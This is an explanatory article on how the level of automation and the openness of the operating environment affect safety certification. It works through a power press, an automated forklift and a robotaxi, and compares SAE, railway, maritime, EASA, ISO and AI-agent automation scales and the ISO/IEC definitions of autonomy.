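# Levels of automation and open or closed operating environments in the certification of safety-critical systems

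## What must be shown before a safety-critical system may operate

A safety-critical system is one whose failure could kill people or seriously damage property or the environment. Examples include railway signalling, an airliner's flight controls and a car's brakes. Makers of such systems generally have to show that they are safe enough before they may operate, and in many industries an independent body examines the evidence. The amount of evidence required depends on the danger and on two features that engineers and regulators use to classify these systems. The first is the level of automation, which is how much of its task the system performs without human action or supervision. The second is the operating environment, particularly whether anyone can describe it completely in advance.

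### The basic vocabulary

Most of the terms come from IEC 61508, the general standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on artificial intelligence in such systems, repeats the core definitions, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is an unaltered national edition of that report. The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. According to IEC (2026), voting on the general part of a third edition closes on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the likely publication date.

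Harm, in these definitions, is physical injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Since nobody can bring risk to zero, safety means "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a particular context, given the current state of the art. Under this definition, an unchanged machine can become unsafe. For example, a press that passed thirty years ago may fail today if better guards have become normal.

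Under IEC 61508, a designer can reduce risk in three ways, in order of preference: removing the hazard, adding guards and protective devices, or warning the user, which is the weakest. Functional safety belongs to the second. It is the part of overall safety that depends on the correct functioning of safety-related control and protection systems "and other risk reduction measures". According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, this last phrase includes non-technical measures. An alert human can therefore count as a risk reduction measure.

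A safety function is what one of these systems or measures does to bring the equipment into a safe state, or keep it there, in respect of one specific hazardous event. Johnson's *IEC 61508 (Definitions)* reproduces the standard's definition of safety integrity, which is the probability that the system performs its safety functions satisfactorily "under all the stated conditions" within a stated period. The standard divides safety integrity into four safety integrity levels (SIL), with SIL 4 the most demanding, and sets a target range for failures at each level. According to a note to the definition, which the OPC Foundation reprints in its reference documents, "SIL 3 controller" means only that the controller can support safety functions up to SIL 3, although people often use the phrase as if the level were a property of the controller itself.

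*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) describes certification as an independent body's determination that a system complies with regulations, which are the rules, policies and laws that a recognised authority sets. Standards are documents, usually written by a panel of experts, that give guidance on how to prove compliance. The organisations that write standards need not certify systems themselves. For example, the foreword to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) states that independent bodies carry out certification and IEC does not.

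The maker's submission may include a safety argument, written up as a safety case. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, take their definition from a 2007 British defence standard, which defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application and operating environment". They contrast this with the older approach of showing that the developers followed prescribed good practice. A safety case has to address the actual product and the environment where it will operate, so the argument may no longer hold if the product is used elsewhere.

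### The classical sequence on a power press

A power press closes a heavy tool on a piece of sheet metal. An operator puts the metal in by hand, so the front of the press has to stay open. A light curtain covers the opening. It is a row of parallel light beams with a receiver at the far end, and the press stops when something interrupts a beam.

The first step is to identify the hazards, and for machines in Europe the usual procedure is ISO 12100. Lundteigen's course notes on machinery safety concentrate on this standard and two others, IEC 62061 and ISO 13849, which deal with functional safety. For this press, the hazards would include the closing tool crushing a hand, a fragment of metal flying out, and the press starting up while a fitter is reaching inside. Each hazard needs an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm is, and a decision on whether the risk is already tolerable,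 which it clearly is not for the crushed hand.

Next comes the specification of a safety function against that event. In plain words it might run: if a hand breaks a beam while the tool is closing, the press stops before the hand can reach the tool, and it does not start again by itself. A specification also needs numbers, and the most important one here is how far in front of the tool the curtain must stand. OSHA's *Machine Guarding eTool*, from the American workplace safety regulator, lists what goes into it. There is the total response time T, which adds up the worst-case stopping time of the press, the delays of the curtain, the control system and the interface between them, and an allowance for variation in the brake. There is the speed K of the hand. And there is a penetration distance P, which depends on the smallest object that the curtain can detect. The minimum distance D is then

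D = K × T + P.

Suppose, for illustration, that a hand moves at 1.6 metres per second, the whole chain takes 0.25 seconds to stop the press, and P is 5 centimetres. The curtain must then stand at least 45 centimetres away. If the brake wears and stopping takes 0.1 seconds longer, the minimum distance becomes 61 centimetres, so a curtain still at 45 centimetres is 16 centimetres too close.

The designer then sets the integrity level. ISO 13849-1 uses a "risk graph", a branching diagram that leads to a required "performance level", that standard's counterpart to SIL, based on how severe the injury would be, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. IFA's *Safety of machine controls to EN ISO 13849* offers guidance on applying it. The designer does this separately for each safety function, as Leuze's *Electro-sensitive protective devices*, a light-curtain manufacturer's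 guide, also notes. The function that stops the tool before it reaches a hand may need a higher level than one that keeps the press from restarting.

Engineers then build the safety function from a sensor (the curtain), a control unit and an actuator (the clutch or brake), which must reach the required level together. Hardware can fail at random, and engineers can estimate how often and add a second channel. Systematic failures, typically programming errors, have a fixed cause in the design, manufacture or operating procedures, and only a change there removes them. Duplicating the hardware does not help if both channels run the same faulty program.

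The last step is verification and validation. The guide to machine safety from ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, follows roughly this order and ends with the same step. In verification, the engineers compare what they built with what the specification requires. They interrupt each light beam in turn, measure the stopping time, and disconnect a sensor to see whether the press stops. In validation, they check whether the finished function controls the hazard on this machine. The article *HSE guidance on safety of hand-fed platen presses* describes an example from November 2009, at a packaging and display plant in Shenstone, England. The control-equipment firm Pilz wrote a functional specification first, then engineered light beams and a safety controller to meet it. The press now stops if anything enters the hazard zone while the press is closing.

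### What the sequence takes for granted

Verification is only as good as the specification behind it, and on the press the specification is very good. That rests on two assumptions.

One is that someone can write down the correct behaviour. For the press, a sentence and a distance are nearly enough. Every test has an expected result, and two engineers who watch it will agree whether the press passed. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, when engineers train a model on examples, the choice of training data replaces a formal specification, so there are no separate statements of required behaviour to check the model against. Even the tolerable level of functional safety becomes hard to define, because how a safety function is defined depends on its specification.

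The other assumption is that somebody can write down a description of the environment. Even for a press, which stands in one place, this description includes the hand speed K and the assumption that hands arrive only from the front. Guards enforce the second assumption. The layout in *Two-Hand Control at Hydraulic Presses*, from the British workplace regulator HSE, has guards at the back and sides and a front guard that restricts the width of the opening. The definition of safety integrity also needs such a description, because a probability "under all the stated conditions" cannot be determined until someone has stated the conditions.

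Rueß and Burton find that traditional safety engineering in general rests on the same foundations, namely well-defined operating contexts and certification regimes that require a correct and complete specification before operation begins. They add deterministic behaviour, which makes testing meaningful, and a responsible human operator to whom the system can hand over. They conclude that these assumptions no longer hold for AI systems. This is too sweeping for a learned component in a small, controlled setting, as they concede when they describe how engineers can restrict such a component or put a conventional safety channel beside it. Their list of assumptions is still useful for identifying what may be missing, since more automation removes the human operator and a less controlled environment removes the well-defined context.

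### An automated forklift

One example is a self-driving forklift truck that fetches pallets, plans its own route between the racks and puts its load where the warehouse software directs. It works in a fenced warehouse among trained staff on foot. For now, only its supervision varies.

A driver on board who is ready to brake is one of those "other risk reduction measures". If the truck's sensors miss a person, the driver stops the truck. The maker therefore has to prove that the brake pedal always overrides the software, and that a driver who has had nothing to do for an hour will notice trouble in time. The second claim may be harder to prove than it sounds, because it concerns human attention and can't be verified from a circuit diagram. A human driver also doesn't always make the system safer. The Bureau of Indian Standards text describes a driver who cannot understand why an automated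 car is going so slowly, takes over, and only then encounters the black ice.

If one person in a control room replaces the drivers of twenty trucks, that person can send help or release a truck that has stopped, but cannot reliably brake for a colleague who steps out from behind a rack. (Rueß and Burton note that emergency braking in cars also requires reaction times well below what humans can manage.) The truck itself must therefore detect people and stop for them, and this safety function needs its own sensor, control unit, actuator and integrity level. If the control room is removed as well, the maker must also account for everything the person there used to sort out, such as a dropped pallet in the aisle or a truck that has halted across a fire exit. Each of these changes adds to what the maker must prove, even though the warehouse stays the same.

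The amount of proof required also depends on where the truck operates. If an unsupervised truck works in a warehouse that keeps people out altogether, behind a fence whose gates cut the power to the trucks when they open, there is less to prove, and the proof looks much like the one for the press. The truck need not recognise a human being, because the gate switch protects people, and an engineer can test a gate switch in an afternoon. So the truck with the least human help may need one of the simpler safety arguments, which makes the level of automation alone a poor guide to how much must be proved.

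If staff walk among the trucks again, the maker needs to know how far ahead the sensors must detect them. A truck might travel at 2 metres per second, need 0.3 seconds to react and then slow by 1 metre per second every second (illustrative figures again). It would travel 0.6 metres before braking and 2 metres while braking, for a total of 2.6 metres. The calculation assumes a dry floor, a load within the limit and people using the walkways, and somebody has to maintain these conditions from day to day. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reports on an American standard that covers such daily duties for firms that use industrial mobile robots.

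In a public yard, where lorries unload and anyone may walk through, the truck must also stop in the rain. Rain halves the grip, so braking now takes 4 metres and the total stopping distance is 4.6 metres. Engineers can measure wet asphalt and put it in the specification, along with low sun in the camera, ice, and a visitor with a pushchair, but the list has no natural end. The safety function is still "stop for people", as it was indoors, yet the maker's evidence must now give some ground for confidence about situations that nobody wrote down. The Bureau of Indian Standards text calls this a new type of uncertainty, beyond the scope of current functional safety assessments.

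Ordinary forklifts have worked in such yards for decades without anyone solving this problem. The driver copes with the pushchair and the ice, and the employer has to establish that the driver is competent. Certifying people is far older than certifying machines; Fisher and colleagues trace it to the craft guilds of the twelfth century. It works because a trained adult knows a great deal that no specification contains. A maker who removes the driver has to replace that knowledge and then prove that the replacement is good enough.

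## How levels of automation are defined

A scale of levels of automation assigns numbers to several ways of dividing a task between people and a machine, from a human doing everything at the bottom to the machine doing everything at the top. The forklift in the warehouse would move up such a scale as its maker removed first the driver and then the control room. Industries have drawn up their own scales, which don't all measure the same thing. Some record who makes a decision, others record where the staff are, and the best-known one, for road vehicles, also records where the vehicle can drive.

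### Ten levels and four stages

One of the oldest scales comes from research on underwater vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control such vehicles from a distance, along with their mechanical arms and sensors, at different degrees of automation. Their ten levels describe how a human and a computer share a single decision. In the wording that later became usual, they run roughly as follows:

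1. The human makes every decision and carries it out, without help from the computer.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options down to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. The computer gives the human a limited time to veto, and then acts.
7. The computer acts and always informs the human afterwards.
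8. The computer acts and informs the human only on request.
9. The computer acts and informs the human only if its own program selects this.
10. The computer decides and acts without involving the human at all.

Suppose the forklift meets a blocked aisle. At level 4, its computer proposes a detour, and the supervisor has to enter the new route. At level 5, the supervisor only has to approve the detour with a click. At level 6, the forklift takes the detour after, say, ten seconds unless the supervisor stops it. The step from 5 to 6 matters a great deal for safety because if the supervisor has fallen asleep, a forklift at level 5 stays where it is, while one at level 6 takes the detour. A manufacturer that wants to count the supervisor as a risk reduction measure at level 6 therefore has to prove that this person is awake, understands the proposal and can react within ten seconds.

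The ten levels mostly concern choosing and acting, so they don't describe well a system that mainly senses and interprets. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A designer rates each stage separately, from low to high, and gets a profile instead of one number. For example, a hospital program that marks suspicious spots on an X-ray rates high on analysis and low on decision and action. A simple autopilot that holds the heading the pilot dials in has nearly the opposite profile, because the pilot analyses and decides while the machine acts. A single scale might place both systems near the middle.

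Parasuraman and colleagues meant their model as an aid to design. They argued that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing it, so a designer should first check how each profile affects people's workload, their awareness of the situation, their tendency to trust the machine too much, and the decay of skills they no longer use. The designer then considers how reliable the machine is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be. For air traffic control, they accepted a high level of automation in acquiring and analysing information, provided the equipment was reliable. For risky decisions, they wanted the computer to do no more than suggest an option, which is level 4 of the ten.

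### The SAE levels for road vehicles

The levels that carmakers and journalists refer to come from SAE International, an association of engineers, which first issued them in 2014 under the number J3016. SAE wrote the 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO published it the same year under the same title, with minor editorial changes, as ISO/SAE PAS 22736.

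SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), a revision dated 20 September, keeps the six levels and defines them by the same roles, but rewords their short descriptions. ISO is revising its counterpart. DIN's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the German standards institute's entry for the project, lists August 2023 as the start. The details that follow come from the 2021 edition.

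J3016 starts from the dynamic driving task, which is everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic. It includes steering, controlling speed, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others, but not strategic choices such as where and when to go. To count as driving automation, a system must perform its part of the task continuously. Automatic emergency braking can stop a car without the driver, but SAE doesn't class it as driving automation because it acts only for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged. The level of a driving automation feature then depends on the answers to four questions.

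Levels 0 to 2 of driving automation are distinguished by whether a feature steers, controls the speed, or does both. If it does neither, the car is at Level 0. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, controls only the speed, so it is at Level 1. A feature that also steers is at Level 2, as long as the driver still supervises it.

At Levels 1 and 2, the driver must watch the road and correct the driving feature when it goes wrong, even if the driver's hands are off the wheel. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the entire dynamic driving task, including detecting and responding to everything around the car.

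Levels 3 and 4 differ in who must be able to perform the fallback. When a sensor fails, for example, or the car reaches the edge of its operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which the feature is designed to work, the fallback is to take over the driving or bring the car to a minimal risk condition. J3016 defines this as a stable, stopped condition. At Level 3, a human, the "fallback-ready user", performs the fallback. In one of SAE International's examples, a traffic-jam feature reaches a crash scene it cannot handle, so it alerts the user, who takes over and drives around the crash. A Level 3 system must be able to continue driving for at least several seconds after the alert. At Level 4, the system itself must be able to reach the minimal risk condition.

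A feature that performs its own fallback is at Level 4 if its operational design domain (ODD) has limits and at Level 5 if it doesn't.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | System does one, driver the other | Driver, with limited help from the system | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver, with limited help from the system | Driver | Limited |
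| 3 | System | System | Human, after an alert | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

To claim Level 4 rather than Level 3, the maker of a feature has to show that the car can reach a minimal risk condition by itself every time it needs one within its ODD. Some cars can pull over by themselves only when there is a free hard shoulder. Such a feature is still at Level 3, because a human has to cover the remaining cases. A car may also have a separate function that stops it in its lane if the user never responds to the alert. SAE calls this a failure mitigation strategy, and it doesn't raise the level either.

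Levels 4 and 5 differ only in the last column. The same division appears in the chart that SAE International (2021) published for the general public, where Level 4 features can drive "under limited conditions" and Level 5 features "under all conditions", with nothing for the human to do at either level. J3016 therefore mixes two classifications in one set of numbers. The steps from Level 0 to Level 4 are about how much the system does without a human, while the step from Level 4 to Level 5 is about the environment.

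Level 4 covers very different operating environments. SAE International's examples include vehicles on a closed campus, a feature that parks the car in a designated car park, and one that drives at high speed on freeways. Safety evidence for the parking feature would be nearly useless for the freeway feature. A robotaxi firm could also add cities for years and remain at Level 4. It would reach Level 5 only when it removed the last operating restriction, even though the human's role would not have changed.

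In the 2026 wording, Level 5 covers "all conditions in which humans can drive", which excludes a flooded road that would stop a human driver too. Nobody can list all of the covered conditions in advance, so a claim to Level 5 is always a claim about an open world, while a claim to Level 4 may or may not be.

### Trains, ships, aircraft, diggers and software agents

The railway grades of automation (GoA) come from the IEC's standards for urban rail and are based on a train driver's tasks. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, drew up four degrees for a review of its treaties, many of which assume a crew on board. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out levels for AI systems in a 2024 concept paper. ISO 7334, *Earth-moving machinery* (2025), covers machines such as excavators and dozers. For software agents, programs that carry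 out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels named after the user's role.

| Scale | Levels | What varies from level to level |
|---|---|---|
| Railway GoA | 0: driving on sight. 1: a driver controls the train, with automatic protection. 2: the train starts and stops automatically, with a driver in the cab. 3: no driver, but an attendant on board. 4: no staff needed on board. | Which of the driver's jobs the system performs, and whether staff travel on the train |
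| IMO degrees | 1: automated processes, with a crew on board ready to take control. 2: remote control, with a crew on board. 3: remote control, with no crew on board. 4: the ship's system decides and acts by itself. | Where the people in control are, and finally whether they control the ship at all |
| EASA levels | 1A: the system helps people to perceive and analyse. 1B: it helps them to decide. 2A: it cooperates by performing tasks under human direction. 2B: it collaborates with the human on shared tasks. 3A: it decides and acts, and a human can override it. 3B: a human cannot override it. | Which stage of the task the system supports, and how much authority the human keeps |
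| ISO 7334 | 1 to 3: the operator has ultimate responsibility for safe operation. 4, in the standard's example: after a failure the machine leaves the haul road and stops by itself. | The roles of the operator and the system in the work and in the fallback |
| Feng, McDonald and Zhang | 1: operator. 2: collaborator. 3: consultant. 4: approver. 5: observer. | The user's role while the agent works |

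A higher number in this table does not always mean more automation. A ship moves from degree 2 to degree 3 when its crew goes ashore, even if its software stays the same. The owner then has to show how a fire would be put out or an engine restarted with no crew on board.

EASA's lower levels follow the stages described by Parasuraman and colleagues, with 1A covering information and 1B covering decisions. Its upper levels depend on the human's authority. Levels 3A and 3B differ in whether a person can overrule the machine, regardless of how often anyone does.

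ISO's scale for earth-moving machines depends on the distinction between an operator and a "supervisor of autonomous system". An operator performs all or part of the work and the fallback, while a supervisor oversees the machine, controls it only indirectly and does not perform the fallback. The standard uses "automation" for a machine that works with operator interaction and "autonomy" for one that works without it, with limited interaction from the supervisor. This sense of autonomy is looser than the one in ISO/IEC 22989, the AI vocabulary standard, which reserves the word for systems that can change their own goals or operating domain.

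Feng, McDonald and Zhang treat the level as the designer's choice, independent of the agent's capability and operating environment. A powerful agent can run at level 1, where the user directs each step, and a poor one at level 5, where the user only watches. In J3016, by contrast, the top level depends on the environment.

### One robotaxi on several scales

A robotaxi might carry passengers in one part of a city with nobody in the driver's seat. It steers, monitors the road and pulls over by itself if a sensor fails. When roadworks block its lane and its software finds no clearly permitted way past, the car stops and sends a request to a control centre. A remote assistant there looks at the camera images and approves the route the software proposes, which the car then drives by itself.

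On the SAE scale this is Level 4, because the car performs the whole dynamic driving task and its own fallback, and the remote assistant only gives advice or permission. If the person in the control centre had to drive the car remotely, the level would change, even though a passenger would notice no difference. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the chair of the J3016 committee places a driverless vehicle that depends on remote driving at Level 3 and one that receives remote assistance at Level 4.

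On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the same car has at least two levels. In normal traffic it acts without approval, which is level 7 or higher, depending on what it reports to the control centre. At the roadworks it waits for approval, which is level 5. If the software offered three routes and the assistant had to choose, the decision would be at level 3. Rating each of the four stages separately is more precise. At the roadworks, the ratings for acquiring information and for action stay high, while those for analysis and decision drop because the assistant interprets the scene and makes the final decision.

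The remaining scales were not designed for taxis, but applying them by analogy shows what each one measures. On the railway scale, the robotaxi is at GoA 4, the highest grade, because it needs no staff on board. It has no obvious place on the IMO's scale, where degree 3 is for ships controlled remotely and degree 4 is for ships that decide every action themselves. The IMO accepted that a ship may operate at several degrees during one voyage, and it would be sensible to treat the robotaxi the same way. On EASA's scale, the robotaxi is at level 3A if the assistant can overrule it and 3B if not.

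Under a note in ISO 7334, anyone who can cause the machine to reach the minimum risk condition is an operator. A remote assistant with a stop button would therefore be an operator, and the robotaxi would count as "automation". If the maker removed the button, the assistant would become a supervisor and the car would move to the higher-sounding category of "autonomy", even though it had lost a safety feature.

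The car's level on the scale for software agents depends on whether the user is taken to be the passenger, who is an observer, or the assistant, who is an approver. By the definition in ISO/IEC 22989, the car isn't autonomous, because the operating company sets its goals and the area where it drives.

Most of these disagreements are about the remote assistant. The SAE level and the railway grade stay the same whether the car requests help once a month or every ten minutes, although the control-centre staff would have a very different job. Their work also affects safety, because an assistant who misreads a camera picture may approve a route into oncoming traffic. AVSC (2026), an industry consortium that belongs to the SAE group, published guidance in August 2026 on training, qualifying and assessing remote assistants for Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles. The guidance also covers recurrent training,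 the design of the assistants' screens and controls, and their well-being. A company that took "Level 4" to mean "no humans involved" would leave these factors out of its safety argument.

### Objections, and what the authors can reply

A level describes the role that designers intended for each party, which may differ from what each does on the road. SAE International gives the example of a driver who neglects the road while adaptive cruise control is on but still has the role of driver. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* describes a crash in October 2025 that killed a family of three. A Changan Qiyuan A07 with its driving assistance on hit a broken-down lorry on an expressway in Jiangxi Province. The car had failed to detect the lorry, and the driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds. The driver's assigned role was to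 watch the road throughout, but the official investigation named over-reliance on the system and distraction as the primary causes.

The level also doesn't measure how well the machine performs its share of the driving. Under J3016, the manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the feature to do, and no set of tests can conclusively confirm it. Two cars can both be at Level 4 even if one brakes for pedestrians much more reliably than the other. SAE does not present J3016 as a measure of safety. One of the document's guiding principles is to be "descriptive and informative rather than normative", and the scope of the 2026 edition states that it "is not a safety standard".

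A level of automation is useful to someone examining a safety argument because it identifies which claims need evidence, though it is not itself evidence for them. At Level 2 the examiner should look for proof that drivers supervise the system, at Level 3 that users take over in time, and at Level 4 that the car can always bring itself to a safe stop.

Another complaint is that a single level can cover different functions. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Taxonomic Odyssey* that adaptive cruise control and lane keeping are both at Level 1, although one controls speed and the other steering, and they feel quite different to a driver. With both switched on, the car is at Level 2. They also object that the 0 to 5 scale combines what the system can do, and where, with what the human must do, and they recommend describing these separately.

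J3016 assigns a level to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car may have several features at different levels. It also defines a feature by its level within a particular ODD, so a maker who follows it would state both. "Level 4" alone is incomplete in the way that "SIL 3 controller" is incomplete without the safety function. If makers always stated the ODD, however, there would be little need for Level 5, which could be Level 4 with an unlimited ODD. Stating the ODD also doesn't show how the work is divided between analysis, decision and action. Separate ratings for the four stages would show this, but a car with ten features would then need forty ratings, which few buyers would read, and several would change whenever the car requested help.

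Kim and colleagues based their conclusions about how people use the scale mainly on a three-hour workshop with seven experts, which isn't much evidence about a whole industry. Their document review gives those conclusions some support, at least for carmakers. The owners' manuals they checked for Level 2 systems from Tesla, Ford, Nissan and others used brand names and left out the SAE levels. The workshop also suggested that engineers and policymakers start with levels in general discussion, then switch to specific features when they develop a car or write a rule. If that is typical, engineers and policymakers, who most need precision, already treat the level as a rough summary.

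Experimental evidence supports the objection that a higher level of automation isn't necessarily better. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber had thirty people perform a simulated control task with different parts of it automated, and made the automation fail several times. People performed best when the machine carried out the actions, but only while it worked. After a failure, they recovered less well if the machine had been carrying out the actions for them. Automating the choice between options lowered their workload and improved their awareness of the situation, but barely improved performance. The effect of automation therefore depends on which part of the task is automated. Because this was a laboratory simulation, it can't establish how drivers behave on a motorway.

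S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that BMW is discontinuing its Level 3 system in the 7 Series and that Mercedes-Benz is expected to drop its own from two models. These systems cost €6,000 to €7,000 and until recently worked only in good weather, at up to 60 kilometres per hour, on approved German motorways. Both companies are now selling advanced Level 2 systems, which are available far more widely but leave the driver responsible. A Level 2 feature can therefore work in more places than a Level 3 feature, and so may have to solve a harder driving problem. Cost, weak demand and liability all contributed to the carmakers' decisions, so those decisions don't prove that Level 2 is safer.

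SAE replies that its levels are "nominal rather than ordinal", as quoted by Kim and colleagues, meaning that the numbers name categories and do not rank them. This is only partly convincing, because the levels from 0 to 4 are ordered by how much of the same task the system takes over. The numbers don't rank safety, quality or usefulness. People understandably read a series from 0 to 5 as a ranking, especially when the 2021 labels ran from "partial" through "conditional" and "high" to "full" automation. Manufacturers have advertised "L2+" systems, and Chinese ones even "L2.9", which would make no sense if the numbers were only names. Kim and colleagues cite a survey, made before any Level 3 car was on sale in Europe, in which 92% of European consumers believed that they could already buy a self-driving car. The levels are not the only cause of this mistake, since brand names containing "pilot"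 probably contributed.

SAE has responded to some of the criticism. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a report for the standard's tenth anniversary, traces how the standard's scope grew from technical terms to human roles, and later to fleets and remote assistance. The 2026 edition of the standard replaces the old labels with descriptions of who does what. Level 2, for example, is now "driver support for steering AND speed", with the driver supervising continually. These descriptions make the human's job much clearer, but the new edition keeps the level numbers.

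A better scale is also hard to design. Kim and colleagues report that one group of researchers looked for clearer names for the SAE levels but found no optimal ones for Levels 2, 3 and 4. Others tried to adapt Sheridan's ten levels to cars, but that scale also caused confusion. Kim and colleagues suggest a detailed description for experts and four simple modes for the public: manual driving, assisted driving, supervised automation and unsupervised automation. These modes would make it easier for drivers to know whether to watch the road, but manufacturers would still have to state separately where the car can drive.

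## Heteronomous and autonomous systems

Under ISO/IEC 22989, the robotaxi is not autonomous even if it needs no help, because autonomy depends on who decides what work a system does and where it may do it.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) defines a system as autonomous if it can modify "its intended domain of use or goal" without external intervention, control or oversight, and as heteronomous if it operates under the constraint of these. An automated system need only function without human intervention "under specified conditions", so a fully automated system can still be heteronomous.

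"Heteronomy" and "autonomy" both contain the Greek *nomos*, meaning law. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant used heteronomy for obedience to an externally imposed law or religious precept, and autonomy for obedience to a law that one imposes on oneself.

### Six heteronomous levels and one autonomous level

ISO/IEC 22989 has a table relating these terms, and ISO/IEC TR 5469 contains a version derived from it. The rows below follow the Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469. The forklift examples are added for illustration.

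| Class | Level | What the system does | A forklift at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Autonomy | Can change its operating domain or its goals without external intervention, control or oversight | Starts working in the public yard because it has found pallets there |
| Heteronomous | Full automation | Performs its entire mission without external intervention | Fetches and stores pallets all shift unaided |
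| Heteronomous | High automation | Performs parts of its mission without external intervention | Drives between the racks alone, but a worker loads it |
| Heteronomous | Conditional automation | Keeps up a specific task while an external agent stands ready to take over | Drives itself with a driver on board in reserve |
| Heteronomous | Partial automation | Fully automates some sub-functions while an external agent stays in control | Holds its speed and its line along the aisle |
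| Heteronomous | Assistance | Assists an operator | Beeps when it gets close to a rack |
| Heteronomous | No automation | Leaves full control to the operator | An ordinary forklift |

Several of the names match SAE's older labels, but the boundary between high and full automation differs. SAE's top level requires an unlimited ODD, whereas in this table a system is fully automated if it performs its whole mission, however small. A robotaxi that serves one district without any help is at SAE Level 4, formerly labelled "high", but counts as full automation here. If it needs a remote assistant's help with roadworks, it performs only parts of its mission alone and counts as high automation. Engineers also use "highly automated" more loosely, for any system that does its whole task without a human within set limits.

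The "external agent" in the table need not be a person. The forklift gets its orders from warehouse software, so its goals come from outside even if no human sees them. According to a note, the levels take account of all the system's components, which for a railway include the onboard, floor and control-room equipment. The system's boundary must therefore be defined before an intervention can be called external.

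The wording of the top row also differs slightly from the definition in ISO/IEC 22989, which has "intended domain of use" where the table in TR 5469 has "operating domain". The intended domain is where the system is meant to work, while the operating domain could simply be where it does work. A system that leaves its permitted area may therefore meet one wording but not the other.

Later revisions do not seem to settle this. National bodies voted from 25 August to 17 November 2025 on a draft amendment, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 1* (2025). The German standards institute's entry for it, DIN's *Information technology* (2025), describes it as adding terms for generative AI. Work on a second amendment began on 26 October 2025, but the project entry, DIN's *Information technology*, does not state its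 subject.

Under either wording, an ordinary driverless car is heteronomous, even at SAE Level 5, although it chooses its own route and manoeuvres. A Level 5 car has no limits left to extend, so it could become autonomous only by changing its goal, for instance by driving somewhere its passenger had not asked to go.

The distinction matters to assessors because a change to the application or operating environment can invalidate the safety case. With a heteronomous system, a person or an organisation makes that change, which is an occasion to examine the safety case again. An autonomous system could make the change by itself, and nobody would know that the safety argument no longer applied.

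### Other definitions of autonomy

Most people who call a machine autonomous do not mean it in the sense of ISO/IEC 22989. ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), a draft of the standard ISO 8373 dated 11 December 2025, defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks "based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". This is close to what ISO/IEC 22989 calls automation. Autonomy in this sense comes in degrees, which assessors can judge by the quality of the machine's decisions and its independence from people. The draft defines a robot as a mechanism with "a degree of autonomy", whereas the definition in ISO/IEC 22989 refers to an "automation system". A factory robot is therefore autonomous to some degree under ISO 8373 but heteronomous under ISO/IEC 22989.

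Other authors reserve the word "autonomous" for machines that have to make difficult decisions. Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, compares a thermostat, an automatic train shuttle, a chess robot, a soccer robot and a driverless car. The thermostat switches on and off at two set temperatures. The shuttle usually has fixed rules for safety, but works out other commands as it runs to suit the load and passengers' comfort. The chess robot has to choose between strategies, and the soccer robot has to do so under time pressure. The car deals with an unpredictable number of other road users under traffic rules that are hard to formalise. For Sifakis, an agent is autonomous if it can achieve a coordinated set of goals by its own means while adapting to changes in its environment, so the thermostat is only automated. He treats SAE Level 5 as full autonomy.

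Sifakis and Harel (2022), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, develop this into an architecture with five functions: perceiving, building a model of the situation, managing goals, planning, and managing knowledge. A car's goals might include avoiding collisions, saving fuel, keeping its passengers comfortable and reaching the destination. These can conflict, so the car repeatedly selects goals from a predefined set that are compatible in the current situation. ISO/IEC would still call this car heteronomous, because its designers wrote the set, although Sifakis and Harel call it autonomous. They also allow the knowledge function to create new goals when the environment changes, which would make the system autonomous by ISO/IEC's definition too.

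A formal definition comes from Kugele, Petrovska and Gerostathopoulos, in *Towards a Taxonomy of Autonomous Systems*, who work at universities in Ingolstadt, Munich and Amsterdam. They divide time into steps and write u(t) for what the user sends to the system in step t. Their four levels depend only on when u(t) is empty:

- **A0, non-autonomous:** u(t) is never empty, so the system needs input at every step.
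- **A1, intermittent autonomous:** after any step, there will be another step with input and another without.
- **A2, eventually autonomous:** there is a step after which u(t) is always empty.
- **A3, fully autonomous:** u(t) is empty at every step.

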